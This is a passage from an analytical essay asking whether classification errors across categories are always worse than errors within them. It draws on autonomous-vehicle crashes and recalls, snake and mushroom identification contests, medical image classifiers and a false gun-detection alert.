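The gap between 99 and 1 comes from the direction of the error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from engineers at Intel and Mobileye, divides perception errors by direction. (MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision.) A Type I error makes a situation look more dangerous than it is and can lead to needless braking. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous, so the car may not brake when it should.

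They wrote these definitions for missed objects, false detections and wrong distances or speeds, but they also apply to labels. Labelling a pedestrian as a car usually understates the danger, and labelling a car as a pedestrian usually overstates it. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. This condition is similar to the one for action equivalence but narrower, because it counts only emergency manoeuvres.

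Understating the danger is usually worse than overstating it, because an unnecessary slowdown mostly just wastes time. The exception is hard braking with another car close behind. Oboril and colleagues calculated that, for two cars travelling at 130 km/h, a false alarm that made the front car brake hard for one second would lead to a severe crash only if the other car was following at less than 20 metres. They therefore left false alarms (Type I errors) out of their motorway estimate.

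Their model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error causes a collision. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they estimated that drivers spend about 20% of their time close enough behind a braking or slower vehicle that failing to detect it would matter. This figure covers missed vehicles, so it isn't the share of wrong labels that matter. The model also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which seems doubtful, since crowded scenes and bad weather can produce both.

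Speed and distance can turn a harmless error into a fatal one. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, figures that Oboril and colleagues use in one of their examples. From 50 km/h, it stops in 19 metres. If it detects a pedestrian in its lane 60 metres ahead but mislabels her and so doesn't brake, it has almost three seconds to correct the label and still stop in time.

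From 100 km/h, the same car needs 62 metres to stop. It would hit her at about 21 km/h even with the correct label from the start, and at about 58 km/h if the correct label came half a second late.

A single number for "pedestrian labelled as car" is always an average over situations, which differ partly in how long the error lasts. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every video frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each. At 100 frames per second, each short miss would last a twentieth of a second and the long one would last five seconds.

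### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving software was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an almost moment-by-moment account of the software's labels. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

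| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
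| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each change of label did more damage than the label alone would have. When the software relabelled an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each relabelling the software treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history of positions, it used the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

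At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the "other" object on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, this was no longer possible. The software recognised the emergency even though it had wrongly labelled her a "bicycle", because it had finally predicted her path correctly.

The effect of relabelling in the crash didn't depend on semantic distance, since a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" erased the history just as a switch from "vehicle" to "other" did. This weakens the crash as support for the rule about categories, even though a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle is the rule's standard example. The correct label alone would not have been enough to predict that the pedestrian would cross, because the software didn't assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But it might have predicted a crossing from her movement if it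 had kept the label "pedestrian" continuously.

The car had time to recover from the early errors. With the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed above, a car at 44 mph can stop in about 34 metres, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds without braking. Almost four seconds passed between the first detection and the last point at which the car could have stopped in time.

When the software did recognise the emergency, it wasn't allowed to brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software was to sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had accepted more danger from hazards the software underestimated in order to reduce the disruption from false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle the added danger.

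The operator was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. It also cited contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

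Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the delay. It reran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and told the NTSB that this version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and so many things had changed that the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the better label.

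### Giving the planner class probabilities

Shah and colleagues tested in simulation whether information about class uncertainty improves driving. They compared two programs that predict how other road users will move. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU is built on the same network but also receives the probability of each class. Both programs sent their predictions to the same rectangle-based planner. A third, simple method assumed that every road user would keep its current velocity.

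The tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what happened next and other road users reacted to the car. The overall score comes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving scenarios, and higher is better. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| How far ahead the planner looked | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
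| 8 seconds | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

At 3 seconds, the differences are small enough to be chance. At 8 seconds, HAICU is clearly ahead of Trajectron++, by more than three standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. Its lead over the simpler constant-velocity predictor is only slightly more than one standard error, which is weak evidence that HAICU is better.

HAICU learned from class probabilities in training, on a different dataset, but nuPlan doesn't supply them, so HAICU had to drive without them. Shah and colleagues credit its use of uncertainty for the safer driving, but its advantage at 8 seconds didn't come from having class probabilities for the objects around it.

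The more likely explanation is that HAICU better estimated the uncertainty in its predictions. On nuPlan, its predictions for 8 seconds ahead were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, even when only the best of five counted, with an average error of 5.7 metres compared with 4.7. But it assigned higher probability to the paths that road users took, and the planner uses the whole predicted distribution to decide how much room to leave.

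The training dataset, which does include class probabilities, provides more direct evidence. On that dataset, HAICU's average position error over 3 seconds was 0.63 metres, against 0.72 for Trajectron++, again counting the best of five tries. HAICU's error was about an eighth lower, but this measures only movement prediction, with no planner involved. The test also compares having all the class probabilities with having no class information, so it doesn't show how much worse the predictions would get if perception passed on only one label and that label was wrong.

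## Does the claim hold for road users and traffic signs?

Some pairs of road objects support the claim well, such as the car and the bus from the first section. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) write in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that confusing a tree with a pole may have no consequences, while confusing a person with a pole may be critical. A car should avoid hitting trees and poles alike, and both stay where they are, but a person may step into the road.

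The second example fits the claim only if the categories reflect what things do in traffic. WordNet groups trees with people rather than with poles, so confusing either a person or a tree with a pole crosses a category boundary, although confusing a tree with a pole is harmless. If the superclasses are "fixed obstacle" and "road user", only confusing a person with a pole crosses a boundary. Testing the claim on roads therefore requires categories made for driving, preferably ones that were not defined by first ranking the harms. Mori and colleagues took their categories from traffic law.

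### Categories from German traffic law

They listed everything that the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, requires the driver of an ordinary car to do, then linked each duty to the kinds of object it concerns. For example, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing creates a duty towards pedestrians, whereas the carriageway only has to be perceived. They also added duties that the law implies, such as not colliding with harmful objects.

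A car's duties towards a general category apply to everything in it, so all its duties towards vehicles also apply to buses. If a car has exactly the same duties towards two kinds of object, they become one legal category, because the car has no legal reason to tell them apart.

The top of the tree is for objects that involve no duties. Mori and colleagues then added the other sets of duties, smallest first, placing each one under a set that it fully contains. Each step down the tree therefore adds at least one duty. When a set could go in more than one branch, they chose the branch using the penalties in Germany's catalogue of traffic fines. The finished tree has 39 legal categories on seven levels. About half of the categories are places and other things that a car can't collide with.

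A second step divides these categories by how likely and how severe a collision would be. It separates obstacles that would probably injure someone from those that wouldn't, and marks animals and children as likely to move erratically. It also separates vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) from the occupants of other vehicles, who have a crush zone around them. This step added only six categories because the legal duties already captured many of the differences.

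Vulnerable road users are hard to fit into a rule based on meaning, because sorting road users by what kind of thing they are gives different groups from sorting them by how easily they are hurt. A motorcycle is a kind of vehicle, and the small tree of road users in an earlier section put cyclists under "vehicle" too. On that tree, labelling a cyclist as a car is a within-category error, even though it mistakes an unprotected person for one protected by bodywork.

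A third step adds everyday names that people and cameras can recognise. Trees and walls, for instance, share a legal category but look nothing alike. Cars and taxis can appear as separate labels with identical duties. Confusing such labels breaks no law, so within-category errors at the bottom of this tree are legally harmless. However, this follows from how the categories were built, because labels were grouped together for sharing all their duties, much like the action-equivalent classes of the previous section.

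### Which legal confusions are acceptable?

Mori and colleagues also looked for cautious errors between the legal categories themselves, which they call conservative estimates. Suppose the software can determine that an object belongs to one category but not whether it also belongs to a narrower one. If it assigns the object to the narrower category, the car will observe every duty that could apply, and perhaps some that don't. With several narrower categories, choosing one could mean neglecting the duties of another, which is probably why Mori and colleagues considered only categories with a single legal subcategory.

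Mori and colleagues found four such cases in the whole tree and rejected two, because a car that wrongly identifies a motorway or a built-up area severely misjudges the permitted speed. In Germany, the usual limit for cars is 50 km/h in built-up areas and 100 km/h on country roads. A car that treated a country road as a town could be travelling at half the speed of the traffic behind it. They considered the possible hindrance or harm to others unacceptable.

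With only two conservative estimates left, they concluded that most errors between legal categories directly break a traffic rule and are therefore critical. They also suggest that training methods that penalise errors by tree distance may not be needed. Errors across a longer distance on their tree break more rules, but how serious each violation is depends on the categories involved.

In their example of an error that is worse in one direction, mistaking a child for a dog may be more serious than mistaking a dog for a child. Their sets of duties can express this difference, even though they don't use them that way. If $R_i$ is the set of duties towards the true class and $R_j$ the set for the predicted label, the duties that the car would neglect are

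$$M_{ij} = R_i \setminus R_j,$$

meaning everything in $R_i$ that isn't in $R_j$. In a simplified version, the duties towards a dog are to notice it and not to hit it, and the duties towards a child are the same plus giving way. If the software labels the child as a dog, the car neglects the duty to give way. If it labels the dog as a child, it neglects nothing and may stop needlessly.

This is strong evidence against the idea that closeness guarantees safety, but weaker evidence about average harm. "Critical" here means that the car breaks a rule, and many violations hurt nobody. The legal analysis doesn't rule out that confusing a person with a vehicle does far more harm on average than confusing one type of vehicle with another.

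Mori and colleagues analysed a single legal text, which they say they picked arbitrarily, and they say they don't know how far another country's law would give the same tree. Their results rest on argument rather than driving data, and they say the categories still need to be validated for the driving task. They also left out two things that matter: changeable attributes, such as the colour of a traffic light or whether a light is flashing, and the different types of traffic sign.

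### When is partial credit deserved?

Engineers usually measure detectors against the labels in a dataset, and some have built the claim about categories into the score. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) studied how well detectors find rare road objects, such as children and pushchairs. It mainly used nuScenes, a collection of camera and lidar recordings from cars (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). The standard nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class, "pedestrian". Most of them are adults, so a detector can score well on the benchmark even if it is very poor at recognising children.

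Peri and colleagues found this when they trained detectors on 18 separate classes. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 81.2 out of 100 on adults and 0.1 on children. The score is average precision, which is high if the detector finds most objects of a class and rarely reports that class where there is none. After several improvements, including a check against a camera-based detector, the score for children rose to 5.3. These detectors date from 2022, and newer ones may well do better.

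They then sorted the errors within each of three superclasses ("vehicle", "pedestrian" and "movable"). The detector most often confused a rare class with the most common class in its superclass. It misclassified emergency vehicles mostly as cars, and rare kinds of pedestrian mostly as adults.

Some of these confusions may be correct labels for a nearby object, because the study matched a detection to any object within two metres. An adult pushing a pushchair is well within that distance of it. Peri and colleagues suspect that some bicycles were recorded as misclassified as cars only because they were next to cars.

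Their hierarchical average precision gives what they call partial credit for such errors. When scoring the class "child", the ordinary version treats a "child" label on an adult as a false report. The hierarchical version ignores it, because adults and children are siblings, meaning classes with the same parent in the tree. A still more lenient version ignores "child" labels on objects of any other class. These are the scores for the improved detector:

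| Class | Ordinary score | Sibling errors ignored | All confusions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 88.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Adult | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Bicycle | 58.5 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Construction worker | 35.8 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| Child | 5.3 | 15.2 | 16.9 |

For every class in the table, ignoring sibling errors raises the score much more than ignoring the other errors. So most of the confusions that lower these scores are within a superclass, as they were for ordinary photographs.

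Peri and colleagues justify the credit by arguing that labelling a child as an adult is better than not detecting the child at all, which is hard to dispute. However, their definition mostly rewards the opposite error, labelling an adult as a child. Suppose a street has 10 children and 100 adults, and the detector finds everyone but labels 5 children as adults and 5 adults as children. Half of its 10 "child" labels are correct. Ignoring the 5 given to adults makes all the remaining "child" labels correct, which raises the score for "child". But the 5 children labelled as adults still count as missed.

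The large rise in the real score for children therefore comes from forgiving labels that probably made the car more careful. Forgiving a child labelled as an adult affects the score for "adult", which hardly changes because there are so many adults.

Whether the credit is deserved depends on what the car would have done differently with the right label. If a child is already running into the road, the right label would probably change nothing, since the car should brake as hard for an adult. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph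 before contact.

Nothing in the accounts of this crash suggests a wrong label. But NHTSA opened an investigation, partly to examine how the car should behave near schools at drop-off time. Other children and a crossing guard were in the area. Recognising a group of children on the pavement gives a car a reason to slow down before any of them runs out, which it may not have if it takes them for adults. The label could therefore matter in the seconds before an emergency, even if it makes no difference once the emergency begins.

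The credit is harder to defend for other siblings. A car should follow the signals of a police officer directing traffic, but it has no reason to follow an ordinary adult's. Other traffic needs to get out of the way of an emergency vehicle on a call. Yet the metric does not count a "car" label on an ambulance, a truck or a bicycle as an error, because nuScenes groups them all as vehicles.

Peri and colleagues say they did not study how better detection of rare classes affects planning or collision avoidance. Their metric shows how much of the detector's confusion stays within a superclass. It is based on the assumption that these confusions are less harmful than confusions across superclasses.

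### Reading one speed limit as another

Speed-limit signs would be siblings on almost any class tree, but the method of Mori and colleagues would presumably put each limit in its own legal category, because each imposes a different duty. Stopping distances give an idea of how much confusing two limits can matter.

Suppose the true limit is 30 km/h and a car drives at whatever limit its software reads. The distance it needs to stop is

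$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time before it starts to brake and $a$ its deceleration. With the figures from the previous section, half a second and 8 metres per second squared, and a person stepping out 20 metres ahead, the results are:

| Limit the software reads | Stopping distance | What happens after 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (correct) | 8.5 m | Car stops 11.5 m short |
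| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | Car stops 1 m short |
| 80 km/h | 42.0 m | Car hits the person at about 68 km/h |

Misreading a 30 speed limit sign as 80 adds 33.5 metres to the car's stopping distance, making it almost five times as long. Misreading it as 50 is an error of exactly the same semantic distance, but the car just manages to stop in time, though it would not if a person were 15 metres ahead.

A cross-category error can be milder than either misreading. If the software took the sign for an advertising board, the car would miss the new limit and might keep to the old one. If the old limit was 40 km/h, the car would be going too fast, but slower than if it had read the sign as 50 or 80.

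The reverse error, reading 80 as 30, makes the car slow to 30 km/h on a fast road. The car stays within the limit, but a driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h gains almost 14 metres on it every second. Mori and colleagues rejected treating a wrongly identified town as a conservative estimate for the same reason.

These figures assume hard braking on a dry road and a car that relies only on the sign. A car that compares signs with a stored map of speed limits could catch many such errors, and one that slows for busy streets whatever the limit would do less damage. So the example can't show how often a misread sign injures anyone. For any category tree that groups speed limits together, it does disprove the claim that every cross-category error is worse than every within-category error. Cross-category errors could still be worse on average.

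### School buses, emergency scenes and poles

None of the recall and investigation records below, mostly from 2025 and 2026, attributes the car's behaviour to its perception software choosing the wrong class, so they aren't evidence that wrong labels have caused real harm. They do show how differently a car may have to treat two similar things.

A school bus is a kind of bus, and in ordinary traffic a car can treat it like any other bus. When it stops for children and turns on its red lights, Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus in 2025, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

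In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", a group that included both public buses and school buses. A software release deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

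So the cars were already stopping or had stopped for the school bus when they made the error. Their software sensibly grouped school buses with public buses, because a car shouldn't obstruct either one. But a car must stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, and the software gave priority to clearing the way for the bus. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

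The cases matter for safety even though none involved a collision and there were few of them for cars that were driving about two million miles a week. Whether an illegal pass harms anyone depends on whether a child happens to be in the way. A letter from the Austin school district in NHTSA's file lists 19 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. In one of them, the car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

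In one later incident, a human remote assistant gave a wrong answer to a question about a class. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students and asked the assistant, who was in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

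The question asked both what the vehicle was and what it was doing, so we can't tell from the assistant's "No" which of them it got wrong. The label "school bus" alone would not have determined what the car should do, because the duty to stop depends on the lights and the stop arm. Mori and colleagues left these changeable attributes out of their tree, and a confusion matrix of classes omits them too. A classifier could therefore label every school bus correctly while the car still failed to stop each time the law required it.

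Waymo's update may not have solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has since opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

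Emergency scenes raise a similar problem, though the source gives less detail about the cause. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA said other automated vehicles had "failed to recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

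That wording covers both perception and planning failures. A car can block a street because it labels a fire engine as a truck, or because it labels the fire engine correctly but doesn't make way. The robotaxi company Zoox filed a more specific recall that month, in which the perception failure is a missed detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software in 105 vehicles might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

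An earlier Waymo recall, in 2024, concerned poles, which Mori and colleagues had used as an example of objects that are harmless to confuse with trees. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, a car could, under certain conditions, hit a pole or similar object in its path if the perception system had given the object a low "damage score". Waymo's software was therefore estimating harm for individual objects, whereas a class tree would have given only each object's type. The recorded fault was that the estimate was too low, which can happen even when the software classifies the pole correctly.

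## Does the claim hold in medicine, species identification and weapon detection?

Biologists' class tree for snakes groups species by descent, which is only loosely related to whether they are venomous. The boomslang, an African tree snake with a dangerous bite, belongs to the same family as the harmless western Natal green snake and looks much like it. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) includes both in its photographs of dangerous and harmless snakes. Labelling a boomslang as a green snake is a fairly small error on the species tree, but it could leave someone untreated after a bite.

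Appearance doesn't follow the tree closely either. The harmless milk snake evolved to look like venomous coral snakes, which belong to a different family, as Miyaguchi, Gustineli and colleagues (2024) note in *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification*. Copperheads and cottonmouths are close relatives and both venomous, and their young are hard to tell apart. Confusing these two is the closest of the three errors on the tree and probably the least harmful, though cottonmouth venom is more medically significant. But the boomslang error is closer than the coral snake error and may be just as deadly.

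### The SnakeCLEF costs

SnakeCLEF is a contest for programs that identify snakes from photographs. Its training photographs cover 1,784 species, about half of all those known. Since 2023 the organisers have given each wrong answer a cost that depends on venom instead of the tree of species:

| True species | Labelled as a wrong harmless species | Labelled as a wrong venomous species |
|---|---|---|
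| Harmless | 1 | 2 |
| Venomous | 5 | 2 |

A correct answer has a penalty of 0, and a program's weighted error is the sum of its penalties over all test observations. If the superclasses are "harmless" and "venomous", every cross-category error has at least as large a penalty as every within-category error. The only tie is between mistaking one venomous snake for another and mistaking a harmless snake for a venomous one.

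The organisers invented these costs to illustrate that missing a venomous snake is worse than other errors, and don't claim that they reflect real risks (Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*). They also assumed that one antivenom works for every bite and does no serious harm to people who don't need it. If that were true, mistaking a cobra for a viper wouldn't change the treatment, so it's hard to see why this error has a cost of 2.

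In reality, each of the hundreds of antivenoms works against only some species. The wrong one could leave a patient about as badly off as no antivenom, so a realistic penalty for confusing two venomous snakes might sometimes be close to 5. Unneeded antivenom can also cause a severe or fatal allergic reaction, although harm from failing to treat a venomous bite is more common.

### Does better accuracy mean less weighted error?

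Miyaguchi and colleagues give both figures for three entries on the public part of the 2024 test set:

| Entry | Accuracy | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, upupup | 72.0% | 687 |
| Organisers' baseline | 39.9% | 1,861 |
| Miyaguchi and colleagues | 0% | 3,790 |

Both measures rank the entries in the same order. But the winner made 53% fewer errors than the baseline and its weighted error was 63% lower, so its average error had about a fifth less weight. Most of the reduction in weighted error came from making fewer errors, and the rest came from making milder ones.

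The entry with no correct answers probably had a bug that scrambled its species labels. It still scored 39.69 out of 100 on SnakeCLEF's other measure, a composite that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out in *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*. The composite is a weighted average of a species-recognition score and four other scores, one for avoiding each kind of confusion, with the most weight given to avoiding labelling venomous snakes as harmless. A program that ignores the photograph and picks a species at random would also score about 40, because only 19.5% of the species on the list are venomous.

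In 2023, the two kinds of measure ranked different entries first. The team BBracke had the highest F1 score, which here counts rare species as much as common ones, but its weighted error was 1,409, compared with 908 for the winners, Hu and colleagues.

When the model was unsure, the program called the snake venomous if any of the five most probable species was venomous. This rule raised the composite score on the public test from 91.98 to 93.65.

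The penalties justify some of this caution. Suppose a program will get the species wrong whatever it answers. If $p$ is the probability that the snake is venomous, a harmless label has an expected penalty of $5p + (1-p)$, while a venomous label always has a penalty of 2. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.25, so the program should choose a venomous label whenever $p$ is higher.

The weighted error also grows with the number of observations in the test, which can make regions hard to compare. Picek and colleagues call the 2024 totals for southern Africa relatively low and suggest that the region's small number of harmless mimics might explain this. The winner's total was 358 there and 1,844 in India, but the southern African test had only 462 observations and the Indian test had 2,395. The weighted error per observation was about 0.77 in both regions. Central America, which has many coral snake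 mimics, had the lowest weighted error per observation, 0.24.

These tests were harder in one way than identifying a snake after a real bite. Etheredge (2024), who came second, notes in *Generalizable Training Techniques for Fine-Grained Long-Tailed Image Recognition* that the 2024 test images came without locations. Only about 125 of the world's roughly 4,000 snake species live in any one place, so someone who knows where a bite happened can rule out most species.

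The 2024 edition of SnakeCLEF appears to be the latest. *LifeCLEF 2026 Teaser* (2026), which describes the wider series that SnakeCLEF belonged to, lists tasks on birds, marine species, plant pests and plants, but none on snakes.

### Edible and poisonous mushrooms

The corresponding contest for fungi penalises errors much more unevenly. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) sets the penalty for labelling a poisonous mushroom as edible at 100 and the penalty for the reverse at 1. Naming the wrong species adds no penalty on this measure if both species are poisonous or both are edible.

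As with snakes, closely related mushrooms can differ in how dangerous they are. The blusher and the panther cap look alike and belong to the same genus, *Amanita*, but people eat the blusher cooked, while the panther cap is poisonous. Confusing the two is a small error if measured by distance in a tree of species, but it receives the highest possible penalty under the contest's rule.

The contest scored species recognition separately. The table shows the results for six entries, with the poison cost averaged over all observations. Teams could submit a different program for each measure, so a row may combine results from two programs.

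| Entry | Wrong species | Poison cost |
|---|---|---|
| Etheredge | 24.0% | 0.082 |
| chirmy | 26.9% | 0.396 |
| IES | 27.6% | 0.081 |
| upupup | 37.7% | 0.072 |
| DS@GT | 39.1% | 1.604 |
| Organisers' baseline | 50.0% | 0.651 |

Accuracy predicts poison cost poorly here. The team upupup had the lowest poison cost but came fifth on species recognition. DS@GT made fewer species errors than the baseline, but its poison cost was two and a half times as high. A poison cost of 0.072 means the program labelled at most about 7 poisonous mushrooms as edible per 10,000 observations, while 1.604 means at most about 160.

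The 100-to-1 penalty ratio justifies far more caution than the snake penalties do. If a mushroom has a probability $p$ of being poisonous, the expected penalty is $100p$ for calling it edible and $1-p$ for calling it poisonous. The program should therefore call it poisonous whenever $p$ is above about 1%. IES, which won on the combined score, used a similar rule that changed an edible label if there was a significant chance that the mushroom was poisonous.

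That seems right for a forager, who usually loses only a meal if the program makes the cross-category error of rejecting an edible mushroom. But a doctor treating someone who has eaten a poisonous mushroom needs to know which species it was, so for her the penalty for confusing two poisonous species shouldn't be 0.

*FungiTastic* (2025), a later benchmark for fungi, kept the rule's penalties of 100 and 1. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (2025) describes a contest on recognising rare species from very few examples.

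### Skin lesions, prostate tissue and pets

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, who call cross-category errors "non-human", tested a way to correct them on three sets of images:

| Images | Classes | Superclasses | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 37 breeds | Cat, dog | 18,500 |
| Skin lesions | 7 diagnoses | Benign, malignant | 1,512 |
| Prostate tissue | Non-cancerous tissue and 3 grades of cancer | Benign, malignant | 2,122 |

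Only the pet categories are based on meaning alone. The prostate and skin superclasses already include a judgement about harm, so they can't be used to test whether closeness in meaning predicts harm.

The correction begins after an ordinary image classifier has given each class a probability. A second program uses only those probabilities to predict whether the top label is wrong. If it predicts an error, a third program predicts whether the true class belongs to the other superclass. If so, the system switches to the most probable class in that superclass. Otherwise it keeps the original label. For example, if the top label is a benign mole and the programs predict that the true class is malignant, the system picks the most probable of the three malignant diagnoses.

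Cross-category errors fell on all three sets, by 34% for skin lesions, 13% for prostate tissue and 8% for pets. Splitting them by direction changes the picture:

| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Skin: wrong diagnosis, right superclass | 94 | 105 |
| Prostate: benign labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |
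| Prostate: malignant labelled benign | 136 | 115 |
| Prostate: wrong grade of cancer | 479 | 487 |
| Pets: cat labelled dog | 848 | 705 |
| Pets: dog labelled cat | 995 | 997 |
| Pets: wrong breed, right species | 2,437 | 2,435 |

On skin lesions, total cross-category errors fell from 220 to 145, but missed malignancies rose by three. The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, which is a real benefit because a false alarm can lead to worry and an unnecessary biopsy. But the paper describes the system as a safety net that cut "dangerous diagnostic errors by 34.1%", and most readers would take that to mean fewer missed cancers.

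Whether the correction helped depends on how much worse a missed malignancy is than a false alarm. If one missed malignancy counts as $k$ false alarms, the weighted total of cross-category errors was $153 + 67k$ before the correction and $75 + 70k$ afterwards. The correction reduces this total only if $k$ is below 26. The total falls by 22% with the snake contest's ratio of 2.5, but rises by 3% with the mushroom contest's ratio of 100. Superclass accuracy rises from 85.5% to 90.4% whatever the value of $k$.

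(An increase of three errors could easily be chance, so the result isn't good evidence that the correction makes a system miss more cancers. It does mean that the experiment gives no sign of fewer missed skin cancers.)

The prostate results were better. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms fell slightly, so the correction reduced the harm from cross-category errors however heavily a missed cancer is weighted against a false alarm. It did so even though the program that looks for errors was barely better than chance on these images. The program that sorted errors into within-category and cross-category did much better.

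Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also see the rise in within-category errors as a good sign, arguing that the system caught severe errors, such as a malignant lesion labelled benign, and turned some of them into milder ones, such as the wrong type of malignancy. The prostate figures fit that explanation, but the skin figures don't, because confusions between two malignant types fell from 30 to 27 while confusions between two benign types rose from 64 to 78. The net increase in mild errors on skin lesions seems to come from benign lesions that were previously labelled malignant and now have the wrong benign label.

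A simpler method achieves most of the gain in superclass accuracy on skin lesions. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the same kind of network to answer only "benign" or "malignant", and it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the full system. They don't report how many malignancies the simpler network missed.

Within-category errors can matter in medicine too. The grade of a prostate cancer helps doctors decide whether to monitor it or treat it, so labelling the highest grade as the lowest could delay treatment. Wrong grades made up 479 of the 670 errors on prostate tissue before the correction, but superclass accuracy doesn't count them as errors. The published totals don't show how many were between neighbouring grades, which would usually matter less.

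Confusing cats with dogs is the clearest case of a frequent cross-category error that does little harm. The original classifier made this error in about 10% of the pictures, while the skin classifier confused benign with malignant lesions in about 15%. Mixing up cats and dogs would at worst annoy someone sorting holiday photographs.

### Objects mistaken for guns

Confusing a phone with a pistol is a within-category error if the superclass is "handheld object" and a cross-category error if the class hierarchy separates weapons from everything else. The consequences depend on who receives the alert and what they do about it, not on which hierarchy is used.

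On October 20, 2025, an Omnilert gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps outside the school. The system had apparently mistaken his crisp packet for a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

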